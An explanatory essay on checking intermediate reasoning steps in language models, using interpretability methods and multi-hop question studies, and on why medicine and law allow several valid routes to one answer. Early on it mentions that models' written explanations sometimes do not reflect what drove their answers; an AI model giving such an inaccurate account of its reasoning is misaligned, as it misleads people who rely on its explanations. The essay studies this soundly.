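# Verifying intermediate steps when medicine and law allow several valid routes

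## What it means to check an intermediate step

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. People use these models to answer questions in fields such as medicine and law. The usual way to test a model is to ask it questions with known answers and count how many it gets right. This count doesn't show whether the model combined the relevant facts or responded to a cue that happens to accompany the right answer.

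Researchers look at intermediate steps to tell these cases apart. An intermediate step is anything a reasoner relies on between the question and the answer, such as a fact, a concept, a mechanism, a rule or a finding. A route is a sequence or set of steps leading from the facts of a case to an answer. In medicine and law, competent people often reach the same conclusion by different routes, so it is hard to say which intermediate step is correct. Much of the research on steps inside language models uses simpler questions with one obvious route, and the methods are easiest to understand for those questions.

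### Written steps and internal steps

A model can write out its reasoning before it answers. Researchers call this a chain of thought, and anyone can check whether each sentence is true and follows from the ones before. The model also does many computations that it never writes out. It splits the text into tokens (words or parts of words), turns each token into a long list of numbers, and revises these lists in a series of layers. Llama 3 8B, a fairly small model from Meta that researchers often study, has 32 layers. The numbers are called activations, and people can't interpret them without further analysis.

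In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish methods that examine a model's written reasoning from methods that examine its internal computation. They point out that studies of written reasoning analyse the final text and not the computation that produced it, and several such studies have found explanations that did not reflect what drove the answer. A model can write a textbook derivation for an answer it reached another way, or compute the right intermediate step and write only the answer.

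One automated tool for checking written steps is the process reward model, a second model that scores each step of a solution rather than only the final answer. Its developers train it on solutions in which every step has a mark. The marks may come from human annotators, or from an automatic procedure that restarts a model from a given step many times and counts how often it reaches the right answer. A high score indicates that a step resembles those that earned good marks in training. It is not evidence that the model that wrote the solution relied on the step, because the scorer's only input is the text.

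### The two-step question

Most work on unwritten steps uses questions that join two facts. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) gave what is now a standard example: who is the mother of the singer of "Superstition"? A person who works it out first recalls that Stevie Wonder sang the song, and then that his mother was called Lula.

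The formal shape is

answer = r₂(r₁(x))

where x is the song, r₁ is the relation "singer of" and r₂ is the relation "mother of". Each relation works as a function: it takes one thing and returns exactly one other thing. The inner part, r₁(x), is Stevie Wonder. He is the bridge entity, the unnamed person, place or thing that links the two facts. His name appears neither in the question nor in the answer, so if there are signs of it in the model's activations, the model has supplied it. The literature calls each step a hop, and questions with two or more of them multi-hop questions.

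A right answer alone does not show that the model took both hops. If the song title and the name Lula occur together often enough in the training text, the model could connect them directly, without first identifying Stevie Wonder.

### How researchers look inside

The simplest instrument is the probe, a small classifier that reads one piece of information from a model's activations. Researchers leave the model unchanged, run many questions through it, and record the activations at a chosen layer and token. They then train the classifier to name the bridge entity from those activations and test it on new questions. Accuracy well above chance means that the information is present at that layer and token in an easily readable form. Low accuracy means only that this kind of classifier could not recover the information from that prompt at that token. Wang and colleagues, who trained a probe at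 every layer to pick out the correct option in multiple-choice questions, warn that the information may still be present when a probe fails.

Finding information in a model's activations doesn't show that the model used it, and this limit matters more for the question of sound reasoning. A hospital file may contain a patient's blood group even though nobody consulted it before making the diagnosis. Similarly, activations may contain the name Stevie Wonder even though the model reached its answer without using it. To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers have to alter it and see whether the answer changes.

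Ablation is the blunter method. Researchers remove or neutralise part of the model's internal activity, for instance by setting it to zero, and see what changes. If the model then fails to produce "Lula", that part contributed to the answer, but researchers still can't tell how, since the model might have used it only to parse the sentence. If the answer stays the same, the part may still have contributed, because the model may have redundant pathways to the same result.

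Activation patching is more specific. Instead of deleting activity, researchers replace it with activity that they recorded while the model processed a different question. Suppose they run the "Superstition" question but insert, at one layer and token, the activations from the same question about "Thriller", whose singer was Michael Jackson. If the probability of "Lula" falls, the model was relying on something at that place that differs between the two questions. The measure is a subtraction:

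effect = P(correct answer, normal run) − P(correct answer, patched run)

Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, used probes to test whether a model represented the entity at each hop, and patching to test whether its answers depended on those entities. They trained small GPT-2-type models from scratch on invented facts about 500 people ("Jennifer's instructor is Robert"), then asked questions with up to four hops. The probes could identify the entity for every hop at the last token of the question, where blind guessing would have succeeded 1% of the time. For patching, they paired questions that differed in the entity at only one hop. Swapping the first entity affected the answer most in the first layer, swapping the second mattered mainly in the second and third layers, and swapping later entities mattered in successively later layers.

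An attribution graph is a diagram meant to show the model's whole route to an answer for a single prompt. The nodes are patterns of activity that researchers have interpreted ("Stevie Wonder", say), and the arrows are estimates of how much each pattern contributed to the next and finally to the answer. To draw one, researchers usually replace parts of the model with an approximation that is easier to interpret, then trace contributions back from the output. For the "Superstition" question, a graph might have arrows from the song to the singer and from the singer to his mother, and perhaps a third straight from the song to the answer. Researchers don't have to decide beforehand which intermediate to look for, which is an advantage over a probe. But the arrows describe the approximation, so researchers still need ablation or patching to confirm that the model itself behaves that way.

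### What the studies of 2024 found

Yang and colleagues looked for each hop separately. They built 45,595 two-step prompts of 52 types from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and ran them on three sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2. To test the first hop, they compared prompts such as the one about "Superstition" with versions that no longer referred to Stevie Wonder, and measured how strongly the activations indicated the first token of his name. The correct description raised that measure in about 70% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

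For the second hop, the researchers shifted the activations in the direction that strengthened "Stevie Wonder" and checked whether the model's response moved closer to its response to the plain prompt "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". It did in about 60% of cases, again compared with 50% by chance. Both hops appeared together in about 40% of cases, compared with 25% by chance. These margins are modest, but results varied widely by question type, and the evidence for the full two-hop pathway was strong for up to 23% of the types. Larger models did better on the first hop but not on the second.

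In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied why a model can know two facts and still fail a question that combines them. They used Patchscopes, which copies an activation into a different prompt that leads the model to describe the entity the activation encodes. In Llama 3 8B, they could recover the bridge entity at the end of the phrase that describes it in 46% of the questions the model answered correctly, and also in 46% of those where it could answer both halves separately but not the whole. Recovering the bridge entity therefore did not distinguish success from failure in this model. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) takes the general lesson of the earlier work to be that models often retrieve the bridge entity correctly but then do not use it in the higher layers.

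Timing seemed to be part of the explanation. The bridge entity first became readable around layer 12 on average in the failed cases, compared with layer 9 in the successful ones. Biran and colleagues suggested that it sometimes arrived too late, after the layers that could have supplied the second fact. To give the model a second pass, they copied activations from a later layer back into an earlier one. For up to 66% of the failed questions, some choice of layers produced the right answer. That figure uses the best choice for each question, picked in hindsight, so it doesn't show how many a practical repair would fix.

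All of this assumes that the model cannot reach the answer through a shortcut, which means relying on a cue that predicts the right answer in familiar cases but does not support it. Two-step questions contain many such cues. A follow-up by Yang's group later in 2024 proposed conditions for a test free of shortcuts. One of its examples is the question of which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The bridge is 1984 and the answer is the United States, but a model could output "United States" because Johansson is American, without using the year. The remedy is to remove questions that a model can answer from part of the prompt.

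Biran and colleagues applied a filter of this kind. They asked each model for "the spouse of the performer" and, separately, for "the spouse of Imagine". If the model answered Yoko Ono to either prompt, they dropped the question about the spouse of the performer of "Imagine". For Llama 3 8B, this removed about one question in eight from a set of 82,020. The filter catches cues in the wording of a prompt, but it cannot rule out that the complete answer appeared in the model's training data. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) rules this out by using invented facts, which no model can have seen before. After training on them, models including GPT-4o failed to combine two invented facts, though they could succeed when one fact was invented and the other was real.

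Newer models still do poorly at this task. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open models with written reasoning switched off, using only questions whose component facts each model could state separately. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron combined two facts from memory in 37% to 64% of cases, and four or more in at most 12%. When the prompt contained the two facts, under made-up names and mixed in with 16 decoy chains, all three models answered every question correctly. The models are weak at combining remembered facts without written reasoning, so a correct answer given without it is poor evidence that the model went through the intermediate step.

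### Where the bridge entity appears

By 2025, the common view was that the bridge entity forms in the early layers and the answer forms in later ones. Biran and colleagues had described this sequence, and Yao and colleagues confirmed it in their small models. Order could then serve as a test, because an answer that appeared before its bridge entity would be suspect.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Layer-Order Inversion* that the final answer often becomes readable at an earlier layer than the first bridge entity. They applied Patchscopes to two-, three- and four-hop questions that the models had answered correctly, reading the first bridge entity at the end of the question's subject and the final answer at the question's last token. In Llama 3 8B, the answer to four-hop questions became readable at layer 4.2 on average, and the first bridge entity at layer 5.6.

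The paper's text reports no inversion for two-hop questions, which is true of the averages. But a count in its appendix shows that inversion is common among individual questions, even the simple two-hop ones used to support the sequential account. Among the Llama 3 8B questions where both entities were readable, the answer came first in 37% of those with two hops, 46% of those with three and 70% of those with four.

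The size of the effect is uncertain because readings from early layers are noisy and Patchscopes sometimes produces a well-known country or city by accident. When Liu and colleagues filtered out the least relevant readings across the whole dataset, the four-hop gap in Llama 3 8B shrank to 0.1 layers (5.8 against 5.9). In GPT-J-6B, the only other model they tested, the four-hop answer still appeared, on average, well after the first bridge entity.

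Liu and colleagues hypothesize that a model recalls likely answers directly from the wording of the question while it also works through the hops, and that this early recall acts something like a hunch. Disturbing this early activity at the end of the question did more damage in GPT-J-6B, the weaker model, than disturbing activity at the subject. In Llama 3 8B it did much less. The hypothesis would fit the tidy order in the models of Yao and colleagues, who linked their invented people at random and so left few associations for such recall to draw on. At least in a model trained on ordinary text, the layer at which an entity becomes readable is not a reliable guide to whether the model used that entity as a step in its reasoning.

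### Why these tests suit entities

Patching still works whatever the order of the steps, because it measures dependence directly. It works so well because bridge entities are unusually easy to identify. Stevie Wonder, for example, has a name, so researchers know what to train a probe to find and can recognise the name when Patchscopes prints it. A physician's intermediate step, such as "the kidneys are holding on to salt", is harder to identify because it can be worded in many ways and overlaps with related ideas.

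Each question also has a single correct bridge entity, the label for its middle step, because Yang and colleagues kept to facts where a relation has only one answer or one that is far better known than the rest. They noted that this condition is hard to meet strictly, even for plain facts about the world.

An entity is also easy to replace. If a researcher changes "Superstition" to "Thriller", the bridge becomes Michael Jackson and the answer becomes his mother, while the rest of the question stays the same. The researcher can predict which name the model should give if it depends on the singer, and then check whether the model gives that name.

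## The assumption that there is one correct chain

Researchers who test two-step questions look for Stevie Wonder because a sound answer to the "Superstition" question has to go through him. Anyone who carries that procedure over to medicine or law relies on an argument of this form:

1. A sound answer must pass through a particular intermediate step, m.
2. A tester can name m in advance.
3. A model that uses m leaves a recognisable trace of it, in its written reasoning or in its activations.
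4. So finding m verifies the reasoning, and failing to find it shows a shortcut.

The premises support only half of this conclusion. If every sound answer uses m, and every use of m leaves a trace, then an answer without the trace is unsound (though the model may have made a lucky guess rather than taken a shortcut). But an answer with the trace may still be unsound, since studies of two-step questions found that models often retrieve the bridge entity and then don't use it.

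### How far the premises hold

Simple entity questions nearly meet the first three conditions, because each has a single bridge entity that a tester can look up beforehand. Even for these questions, the assumption about traces is the weakest, since Liu and colleagues found that the answer often becomes readable before the bridge entity does.

In *HOLogicBench*, a test of reasoning with rules from law and finance, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) caution that a step missing from a model's text may still have played a part in its internal reasoning.

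In medicine and law, the first problem is the assumption that all sound answers share a step. Other fields have this problem too. For *Unveiling Fine-Grained Visual Traces* (2026), a test of graduate-level science and engineering, experts looked for correct solutions that differed in substance from the standard one. They found at least one for 72 of the 283 problems, including 34 of the 111 in engineering but only 1 of the 30 in mathematics. These are minimum figures, because the experts could count only the solutions that they or their software found.

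### Ketoacidosis by two routes

Diabetic ketoacidosis is a life-threatening complication of diabetes. When the body is very short of insulin, it breaks down fat, and the liver turns the fatty acids into ketones, which make the blood acidic. Suppose a 24-year-old woman with type 1 diabetes arrives at an emergency department, and the doctors need to work out what is wrong with her.

One physician starts from the blood results. The pH is 7.22 and the bicarbonate is 9 mmol/l, both low, so the patient has a metabolic acidosis. The physician then calculates the anion gap:

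anion gap = sodium − (chloride + bicarbonate) = 135 − (100 + 9) = 26 mmol/l

*Hyperglycaemic crises in adults with diabetes* (Umpierrez, Davis and colleagues, 2024), a consensus report by European and American specialists, treats an anion gap above 12 as high. A high gap means the blood contains acid that the routine measurements used to calculate it leave out, and in a patient with diabetes ketones are an obvious candidate.

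Another physician diagnoses from the history and examination. The patient has missed her insulin injections, has been thirsty and passing a lot of urine since yesterday, and is vomiting. She is breathing deeply, which is the body's response to acidosis, and her breath smells of fruit because it contains acetone, a breakdown product of ketones. This physician can recognise ketoacidosis without calculating the anion gap. If the tester's m is "high anion gap", the tester will find no trace of it and mark a competent diagnosis as a shortcut.

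However, the two routes don't support exactly the same claim. Umpierrez and colleagues require three criteria to establish the diagnosis: diabetes or a glucose level of at least 11.1 mmol/l, raised ketones, and acidosis. The clinical picture justifies strongly suspecting the diagnosis and ordering tests. That is enough to answer an exam question about the most likely diagnosis, but not to establish the diagnosis without the tests. Whether a route is admissible therefore depends partly on the question.

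Even a physician who works from blood results doesn't have to use the anion gap. About a third of patients have a mixed disturbance, for instance because vomiting makes the blood less acidic, and Umpierrez and colleagues don't recommend the gap as a first-line criterion. Specialists have long disagreed about using it. *Treatment of Diabetic Ketoacidosis (DKA)/Hyperglycemic Hyperosmolar State (HHS)*, a 2017 comparison of British and American practice, lists the gap among the American criteria and marks it "not applicable" for the British ones. *Diabetic Ketoacidosis*, a review that appeared after the 2024 consensus, still defines the condition by an anion gap acidosis. A verifier using a reference chain based on one of these documents could mark down a physician who had learned from another.

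Diagnosing ketoacidosis from blood sugar alone would be a real shortcut. Very high sugar usually accompanies ketoacidosis, but about 10% of patients with the condition have a glucose level below 11.1 mmol/l. Very high sugar also occurs in the hyperosmolar hyperglycaemic state, a different emergency without significant ketosis or acidosis. A tester can use both kinds of case to detect the shortcut, because they would mislead a reasoner who relied on sugar but not one who relied on ketones and acidity. The tester does not need to know whether the reasoner ever considered the anion gap.

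### A claim with two defects

Suppose an investor sues an accounting firm, claiming that its careless audit led her to buy worthless shares. The law gives her six years to sue, and she files after seven. The firm carried out the audit for the company that issued the shares, and on these facts it owed outside investors no duty of care. One judge compares the dates and dismisses the claim because she filed too late. Another examines the relationship between the firm and the investor and dismisses it because the firm owed her no duty. Either ground is enough to dismiss the claim, so neither judge has to mention the other's.

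The logic is easier to see with the conditions written out:

claim succeeds = in time AND duty owed AND duty breached AND loss caused

Every sound route to the conclusion that the claim succeeds must establish all four conditions, but one false condition is enough for the claim to fail, so each false condition provides a separate route to that result. Similarly, a physician needs three findings to diagnose ketoacidosis but can rule it out if any one of them is missing.

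Wu and colleagues use this logic to list every minimal sufficient derivation for each of their 1,379 cases. Such a derivation supports the answer without needless evidence or steps. The cases average 192 derivations each, but most of these come from the finance cases, which involve university expense claims. The 300 legal cases average about nine.

The program can produce a complete list because the rules are fixed and finite. The legal cases use simplified provisions of Chinese criminal law and invented regulations. A legal standard such as reasonable care has no fixed list of conditions, so someone would have to invent one before the counting could start.

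The dismissal of the investor's claim is overdetermined, because either of the two grounds is enough on its own. This undermines the kind of test that works for "Superstition". If a tester changes the filing date so that the investor sued in time, the correct answer is still dismissal. A model that had relied entirely on the date could switch to the missing duty and give the same answer, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the date had played no part. To test reliance on the date, the tester would first have to change the facts so that the firm did owe her a duty.

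### When two routes differ

Reasoning can vary in many ways without becoming a different route. A useful test is whether some change in the facts would defeat one version but not the other. A new filing date defeats the argument about time but not the one about duty, so these are different routes. Writing "ketones in the blood" instead of "ketonaemia" does not create a different route, because no change in the facts could make only one of them true.

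| Difference | Example | What a verifier should do |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | "Ketonaemia" for "ketones in the blood" | Ignore it |
| Coarser grain | "Lack of insulin made the blood acidic", with no mention of fat or ketones | Ignore it, unless the question turns on a missing step |
| Another order | Checking ketones before pH, or pH before ketones | Ignore it, unless the order has a meaning |
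| Other evidence | Fruity breath instead of a blood test as the sign of ketones | Accept the shared step, but check the evidence for it |
| Another mechanism | Blood sugar falls because of insulin, or because of fluids | Check it as a separate route |
| Another legal ground | Out of time, or no duty owed | Check it as a separate route |

Order matters in a causal claim. Ketones make the blood acidic, so a solution in which acidity produces the ketones contains an error. Order can also matter when rules have ordered branches. Wu and colleagues ignore the order of premises when they compare derivations, but when a rule applies only after an earlier one has failed, they keep the proof of that failure.

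A verifier needs to check the evidence for an intermediate step separately, because two people can reach the same step with evidence of unequal strength. The usual urine test for ketones doesn't detect β-hydroxybutyrate, the main acid in ketoacidosis, and can underestimate the condition early on. Umpierrez and colleagues recommend measuring that acid directly in the blood. A verifier that checked only for the statement "ketones are high" would not distinguish a urine result from a direct blood measurement.

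The row on mechanisms comes from the treatment of the same illness. Insulin lowers blood sugar, but intravenous fluids also lower it by roughly 2.8 to 3.9 mmol/l per hour without insulin, partly because they help the kidneys excrete glucose. Both explanations correctly predict that a treated patient's sugar will fall, but their predictions differ for a patient who has received only fluids.

The hardest difference to settle is how finely to divide the reasoning into steps, because any step can be divided further. Wu and colleagues choose what counts as one step. Looking up a number in a table, for example, can count as one step however many rows the program searches. A finer division could produce a different number of routes, so their average of 192 routes depends on this choice as well as on the cases.

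A verifier for ordinary prose has no formal rules to compare, so it must judge which differences matter. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) does this for seventh-grade students' errors, using a language model to group wrong solutions by misconception and keep one from each group. This removes paraphrases, provided the model recognises the misconception.

### Several routes and several answers

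Questions with several acceptable answers pose a different problem. *BioHopR* (Kim, Abdulle and Wu, 2025) includes two-step medical questions, such as one that asks for a disease treated by a drug with a given side effect. The facts come from PrimeKG, a database that links drugs, diseases, proteins and symptoms. Any disease that the database connects to any such drug counts as correct. The set has 7,633 two-step questions and 279,738 accepted answers, or about 37 per question.

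A tester can deal with this by adding more answers to the key. If each accepted answer has only one chain behind it, the tester can then look for the bridge that belongs to the model's answer. A longer key would not help with the investor's claim, which has one answer, dismissal, with two chains behind it. Some BioHopR answers also have several chains, since two drugs with the same side effect may treat the same disease, but Kim and colleagues don't check which drug the model used. They count an answer as correct if its meaning is close enough to that of any entry in the key, according to a similarity measure.

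OpenAI's o3-mini did best, with 38% on one-step questions and 15% on two-step ones. The two-step results look unreliable, though, because three OpenAI models scored exactly 14.57%, and two of them, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, had identical scores on all 12 types of question. Kim and colleagues suggest that the models may share some reasoning ability, but an error in the evaluation seems more likely.

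The answer key also has gaps. It lists 202 side effects for the diabetes drug troglitazone, yet Kim and colleagues report that models gave relevant answers that the key omits, such as liver damage. The drug left the American market in 2000 because it damaged patients' livers.

### Why mechanisms and standards are hard to swap

A mechanism, unlike a bridge entity, is a set of relations among many things, and someone has to decide where it begins, which relations matter and how finely to divide them. A legal standard is a way of weighing circumstances, so two judges can both apply the reasonable care standard correctly even if one emphasizes how likely the harm was and the other how easily the defendant could have prevented it. A researcher needs a label for the intermediate step to train a probe, but in these cases sound reasoners may not use the same step.

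Swapping is even harder. A tester can replace "Superstition" with "Thriller" without changing the rest of the question. But to make lactic acid the cause of the young woman's acidosis instead of ketones, the tester would also have to change the ketone result, the smell of her breath and probably her history. If the model then gave a different diagnosis, any of these changes could be the reason.

Legal standards raise a similar difficulty. A tester might replace reasonable care with strict liability, under which defendants must pay for harm however careful they were. Evidence about precautions would then go from very important to irrelevant. If the tester kept the standard and changed only one circumstance, the result might stay the same because other circumstances outweighed it. Competent lawyers might also disagree about the correct result after the change, whereas anyone can look up the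 name of Michael Jackson's mother.

### The DrugMechDB test of GPT-4o

Researchers have nevertheless tried to compare a model's mechanisms with a reference. *DrugMechDB* (Gonzalez-Cavazos, Tanska and colleagues, 2023) represents the way a drug treats a disease as a path from the drug, through proteins and biological processes, to the disease. It contains 5,666 paths for 4,583 drug-disease pairs. Its curators worked from prose descriptions, mainly in drug reference works.

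Gonzalez-Cavazos and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the most suitable relationships "can be subjective" and warn users that the literature describes several possible mechanisms in some cases. For consistency, their curators followed a guide for dropping details that added little and merging runs of related steps into one, so the database's level of detail is set by convention.

In *How Well Do LLMs Understand Drug Mechanisms?*, Mohan and Karaletsos (2025) randomly drew 1,000 drug-disease pairs from this database and asked the August 2024 version of GPT-4o for the mechanism of each. They added 1,000 false pairs. In half of these, the drug was one that doctors should not give for the disease, and in the other half, the drug and disease had no direct link. For the false pairs, the model was supposed to report that it could find no valid mechanism.

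They asked the questions in three ways. One version named the disease, another called it "a new disease" and gave only the entities next to it on the reference path (usually one or two), and the third gave both the name and those entities. A program then used approximate text matching to compare the model's interior nodes, meaning everything between the drug and the disease, with the reference. It left out any entities that the prompt had supplied.

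| Result | Disease named | Neighbouring entities only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a mechanism for a real pair | 85% | 89% | 90% |
| Gave none for a false pair | 98% | 97% | 97% |
| Interior nodes that matched | 37% | 50% | 51% |
| Links consistent in direction | 90% | 98% | 98% |

The top row counts any mechanism, right or wrong. When GPT-4o returned a mechanism for a named disease, on average only about a third of its interior nodes matched the reference. Mohan and Karaletsos take this to indicate "different expressions of the same MoA" (mechanism of action). They believe the neighbouring entities raised the score by indicating which version to return.

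Comparisons between databases give this reading some support, because they also produce low matches without a language model. Gonzalez-Cavazos and colleagues checked DrugMechDB against another network, built from 18 sources, and found only 29% of DrugMechDB's links in it, even when they ignored the type of relation. *KGML-xDTD*, which presents a system for predicting drug treatments, compared an earlier version of DrugMechDB with a third network. Only 472 of 3,327 drug-disease pairs had a three-link path in that network whose nodes all appeared in the DrugMechDB mechanism. The system's developers attribute this partly to incomplete networks and imperfect name matching.

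Other evidence in the study is weaker than it looks. The high scores for direction cover only the nodes that the program matched, so they are little evidence about the other two-thirds. The neighbouring entities may have pointed GPT-4o to a version of the mechanism, but they may also have supplied a fact it didn't know. Some unmatched nodes are probably synonyms or summaries, some may belong to another real mechanism, and some may be wrong. Text matching can't distinguish these cases, so 37% is not an estimate of how often GPT-4o got a step right.

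A further experiment by Mohan and Karaletsos suggests how much the choice of reference can matter. They told models that one interior link of a drug's mechanism was inactive in certain patients, and asked whether the drug would still work. They chose links whose loss cut the only connection between drug and disease in the reference, so the expected answer was that the drug would fail completely. GPT-4o gave that answer 21% of the time. When they also accepted the answer that the drug was only partly blocked, GPT-4o's score rose to 85%.

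"Partly blocked" was sometimes correct. In one case a model's output described other pathways from the drug to the disease, and Mohan and Karaletsos confirmed this by searching the web. The reference was incomplete, so cutting the only path it listed left the others intact.

In other cases the same answer was a mistake. In a related test, Mohan and Karaletsos told o4-mini that ceftriaxone, an antibiotic that works by suppressing a bacterial protein, now made that protein more active. The model reasoned that a higher dose might still suppress the protein, when it would actually make the protein more active. Mohan and Karaletsos conclude that the models' true accuracy on these questions lies between the strict and the relaxed scores.

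## How physicians reach one diagnosis by different routes

The physician who calculated the young woman's anion gap and the one who noticed her fruity breath relied on different evidence for ketoacidosis, and may also have reasoned differently. Psychologists and medical educators have studied diagnostic reasoning since the 1970s, partly to find out what experts do that students don't. *Research in medical problem solving* (Hardin, 2003) reviews the main models, in which physicians test hypotheses, match patients to remembered patterns of illness or estimate probabilities.

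### Four ways to diagnose heart failure

Take a 68-year-old man who had a heart attack some years ago. He gets short of breath when he lies flat, his ankles are swollen, the veins in his neck bulge, and his doctor hears crackles at the base of both lungs. He has heart failure, which means his heart can't pump blood as well as his body needs.

A doctor who has seen many such patients may recognise the condition almost at once. Researchers explain this pattern recognition with the illness script, an organised memory of a disease. Feltovich and Barrows (1984) divided these scripts into the conditions that make a disease likely (an earlier heart attack), the fault in the body (a weak pump) and the consequences (breathlessness and swelling). *Script Concordance Tests* (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008), a guide to a test based on this theory, gives the example of an ear, nose and throat specialist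 who treats a patient with vertigo and then sees one with a lump in the neck. For the second patient, the specialist thinks of a different set of likely diseases, questions and examinations.

A doctor who doesn't recognise the pattern may test hypotheses instead. She suspects either heart failure or chronic lung disease, and orders a blood test for natriuretic peptide, a hormone the heart releases under strain. A normal level would count strongly against heart failure. Elstein, Shulman and Sprafka described this method in *Medical Problem Solving* (1978) after watching physicians question actors who played patients. The physicians formed hypotheses within minutes, but those their colleagues rated as outstanding did so in much the same way as the others. Researchers then turned from general problem-solving methods to what physicians know. *Knowledge Based Approaches to the Study of Medical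 Problem Solving*, by Groen, Feltovich and colleagues, presents a symposium on this change.

In forward reasoning, a doctor works from the findings towards a diagnosis without first choosing a hypothesis. For example, if the neck veins bulge, pressure in the right side of the heart is probably high. If that pressure is high and the lungs contain fluid, the heart is probably failing. In backward reasoning, the doctor starts from a suspected disease and looks for the findings it would explain.

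Causal reasoning uses pathophysiology, the study of how disease disturbs the body, to explain a patient's findings. For example, a heart attack can damage the heart muscle so that it pumps less blood. Pressure then builds up in the veins that drain the lungs, and fluid leaks into the air sacs. A doctor can follow this chain in either direction, so causal reasoning overlaps with forward and backward reasoning.

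These four descriptions may cover fewer than four routes, since the same change in the facts may defeat more than one of them. A doctor who infers heart failure from bulging veins and a doctor who suspects heart failure and then checks the veins depend on the same finding, so a verifier can usually ignore the difference in direction. The doctor who ordered the hormone test took a different route, because a faulty laboratory result would mislead her but not a colleague who relied on the veins.

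### Forward reasoning and accuracy

The best-known evidence on the direction of reasoning comes from a 1986 study by Patel and Groen. They gave seven cardiologists a written case of acute bacterial endocarditis, an infection of the heart's inner lining, and asked them to explain it. The researchers then traced how each explanation linked the statements in the text to the diagnosis.

Physicians who got the diagnosis right gave explanations that fitted a model of pure forward reasoning, in which findings in the text triggered causal rules that led to the diagnosis. The text didn't contain these rules, so they seemed to come from what the physicians already knew. Physicians who got the diagnosis wrong tended to mix forward and backward reasoning. They worked from a broad hypothesis down to the findings, or brought in irrelevant rules. The following year, Groen and Jerney (1987), in *From Children's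 Arithmetic To Medical Problem Solving*, treated forward reasoning by experts as an established finding.

Seven physicians and one case are a small basis for a general rule. The physicians also explained the case after reading it, so their explanations may show how they organised their account afterwards rather than the order in which they reasoned. Familiarity could produce both results, since a physician who knows a disease well is likely to diagnose it correctly and explain it directly. Experts, too, work backward when part of a case is unfamiliar or uncertain, and sometimes they leave that part unexplained.

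Backward reasoning may therefore be a sign of a hard case rather than a cause of error. A verifier that marked down a language model for naming a hypothesis early would penalise a method that competent physicians use every day.

### Why experts may mention fewer mechanisms

A cardiologist who diagnoses heart failure may not mention the kidneys at all, although they help to cause the swelling. Boshuizen and Schmidt explain such omissions by knowledge encapsulation, the compression of biomedical detail into a clinical concept. In the case of heart failure, it would go roughly like this:

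1. A student learns the links separately. A damaged heart pumps less blood, pressure rises in the veins from the lungs, and fluid leaks into the air sacs. The kidneys receive less blood and respond by retaining salt and water, which adds to the swelling in the legs.
2. The student uses these links in one case after another and begins to skip the middle ones, going straight from "damaged muscle" to "fluid in the lungs".
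3. The concept "heart failure" comes to stand for the whole chain.
4. As the student treats patients, the concept becomes connected to the kinds of people who develop the condition and the way they look when they arrive. It is now part of an illness script.

A cardiologist can write "heart failure, start a diuretic" where a student would write out the whole chain of mechanisms. If a tester counted the mechanisms written down, the student would score higher.

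Boshuizen and Schmidt tested this idea in *On the Role of Biomedical Knowledge in Clinical Reasoning by Experts, Intermediates and Novices* (1992). In their first experiment, people at several levels of medical expertise thought aloud as they diagnosed a case. The more expert they were, the less biomedical knowledge they used. Goos, Schubach and colleagues (2016), in *Validation of undergraduate medical student script concordance test (SCT) scores*, likewise cite research in which experts drew on less biomedical knowledge than novices when explaining medical procedures. But the evidence is mixed, and Boshuizen and Schmidt acknowledged that some earlier work, including Lesgold's, suggested the opposite.

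Experts might use less biomedical knowledge because they have forgotten it, because they still have it but don't apply it to patients, or because they have encapsulated it. In a second experiment, participants thought aloud about a case and then explained the biology behind it. The experts showed deeper biomedical knowledge than the students, which makes forgetting an unlikely explanation.

The second experiment is weaker evidence against the possibility that experts have the knowledge but don't apply it. An explanation given after the diagnosis shows that the physician knows the mechanism, but not that the physician used it to reach the diagnosis. Probes of language models have the same limitation.

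Patel and her co-workers favoured another account, in which clinical knowledge and basic science are largely separate. They had found that students and clinicians often failed to work basic science into their explanations of cases. On this view, the cardiologist may not reason about the kidneys at all. The diagnosis can still be sound, because doctors have observed in a great many patients that these findings go with heart failure. On either account, an expert who leaves out a step may still have a reason for the diagnosis, having either compressed the mechanism or taken a valid route that doesn't need it.

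Brevity is not a reliable sign of expertise. A student who guesses "heart failure" also leaves out the kidneys' role, and an expert may skip a finding because it doesn't fit. Brevity is even harder to interpret in a language model, because nobody has shown that models compress knowledge as physicians seem to. Asking the model to explain the mechanism would test its knowledge but wouldn't show how it reached the answer.

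### Scoring against a panel that disagrees

Medical schools needed a way to test students on cases where experts reach different judgments. An ordinary multiple-choice question has one right answer, and examiners usually discard it if a panel of experts disagrees. Charlin and colleagues developed the script concordance test in 2000 to make use of such disagreement. Each question describes an uncertain case, suggests a diagnosis or treatment, and adds a new finding. The test-taker marks on a scale from −2 to +2 how much the finding strengthens or weakens the case for that option.

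Goos and colleagues give the example of a 25-year-old woman with severe pain in her lower right abdomen. Suppose you are considering ovarian torsion, in which an ovary twists and loses its blood supply. You then learn that her beta-HCG, a pregnancy hormone, is 820 units per litre, when the normal level is below 5. Does torsion become more likely, less likely or neither?

The scoring key comes from experienced clinicians who take the test individually. The usual rule is

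credit = panellists who chose the answer ÷ panellists who chose the most popular answer

Suppose that ten surgeons answer the question about torsion. Six choose −1, three choose 0, and one chooses −2.

| Answer | Surgeons | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1 | 1 ÷ 6 = 0.17 |
| −1 | 6 | 6 ÷ 6 = 1 |
| 0 | 3 | 3 ÷ 6 = 0.5 |
| +1 | 0 | 0 |
| +2 | 0 | 0 |

The examiner averages the credits over all the questions and multiplies by 100. The surgeons would average about 77 on this question because four of them did not give the most popular answer. This is why panel members don't score 100 on their own test. In other specialties, panel members have usually averaged in the 80s, according to *The script concordance test in radiation oncology* (Lambert, Gagnon and colleagues, 2009).

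Fournier and colleagues report that questions on which panellists disagree distinguish levels of clinical experience better than questions on which they agree. Very wide disagreement doesn't help, however, because it reflects noise. The researchers recommend at least 15 panellists for an important examination, find little benefit beyond 20, and warn that panels of fewer than 10 produce more error.

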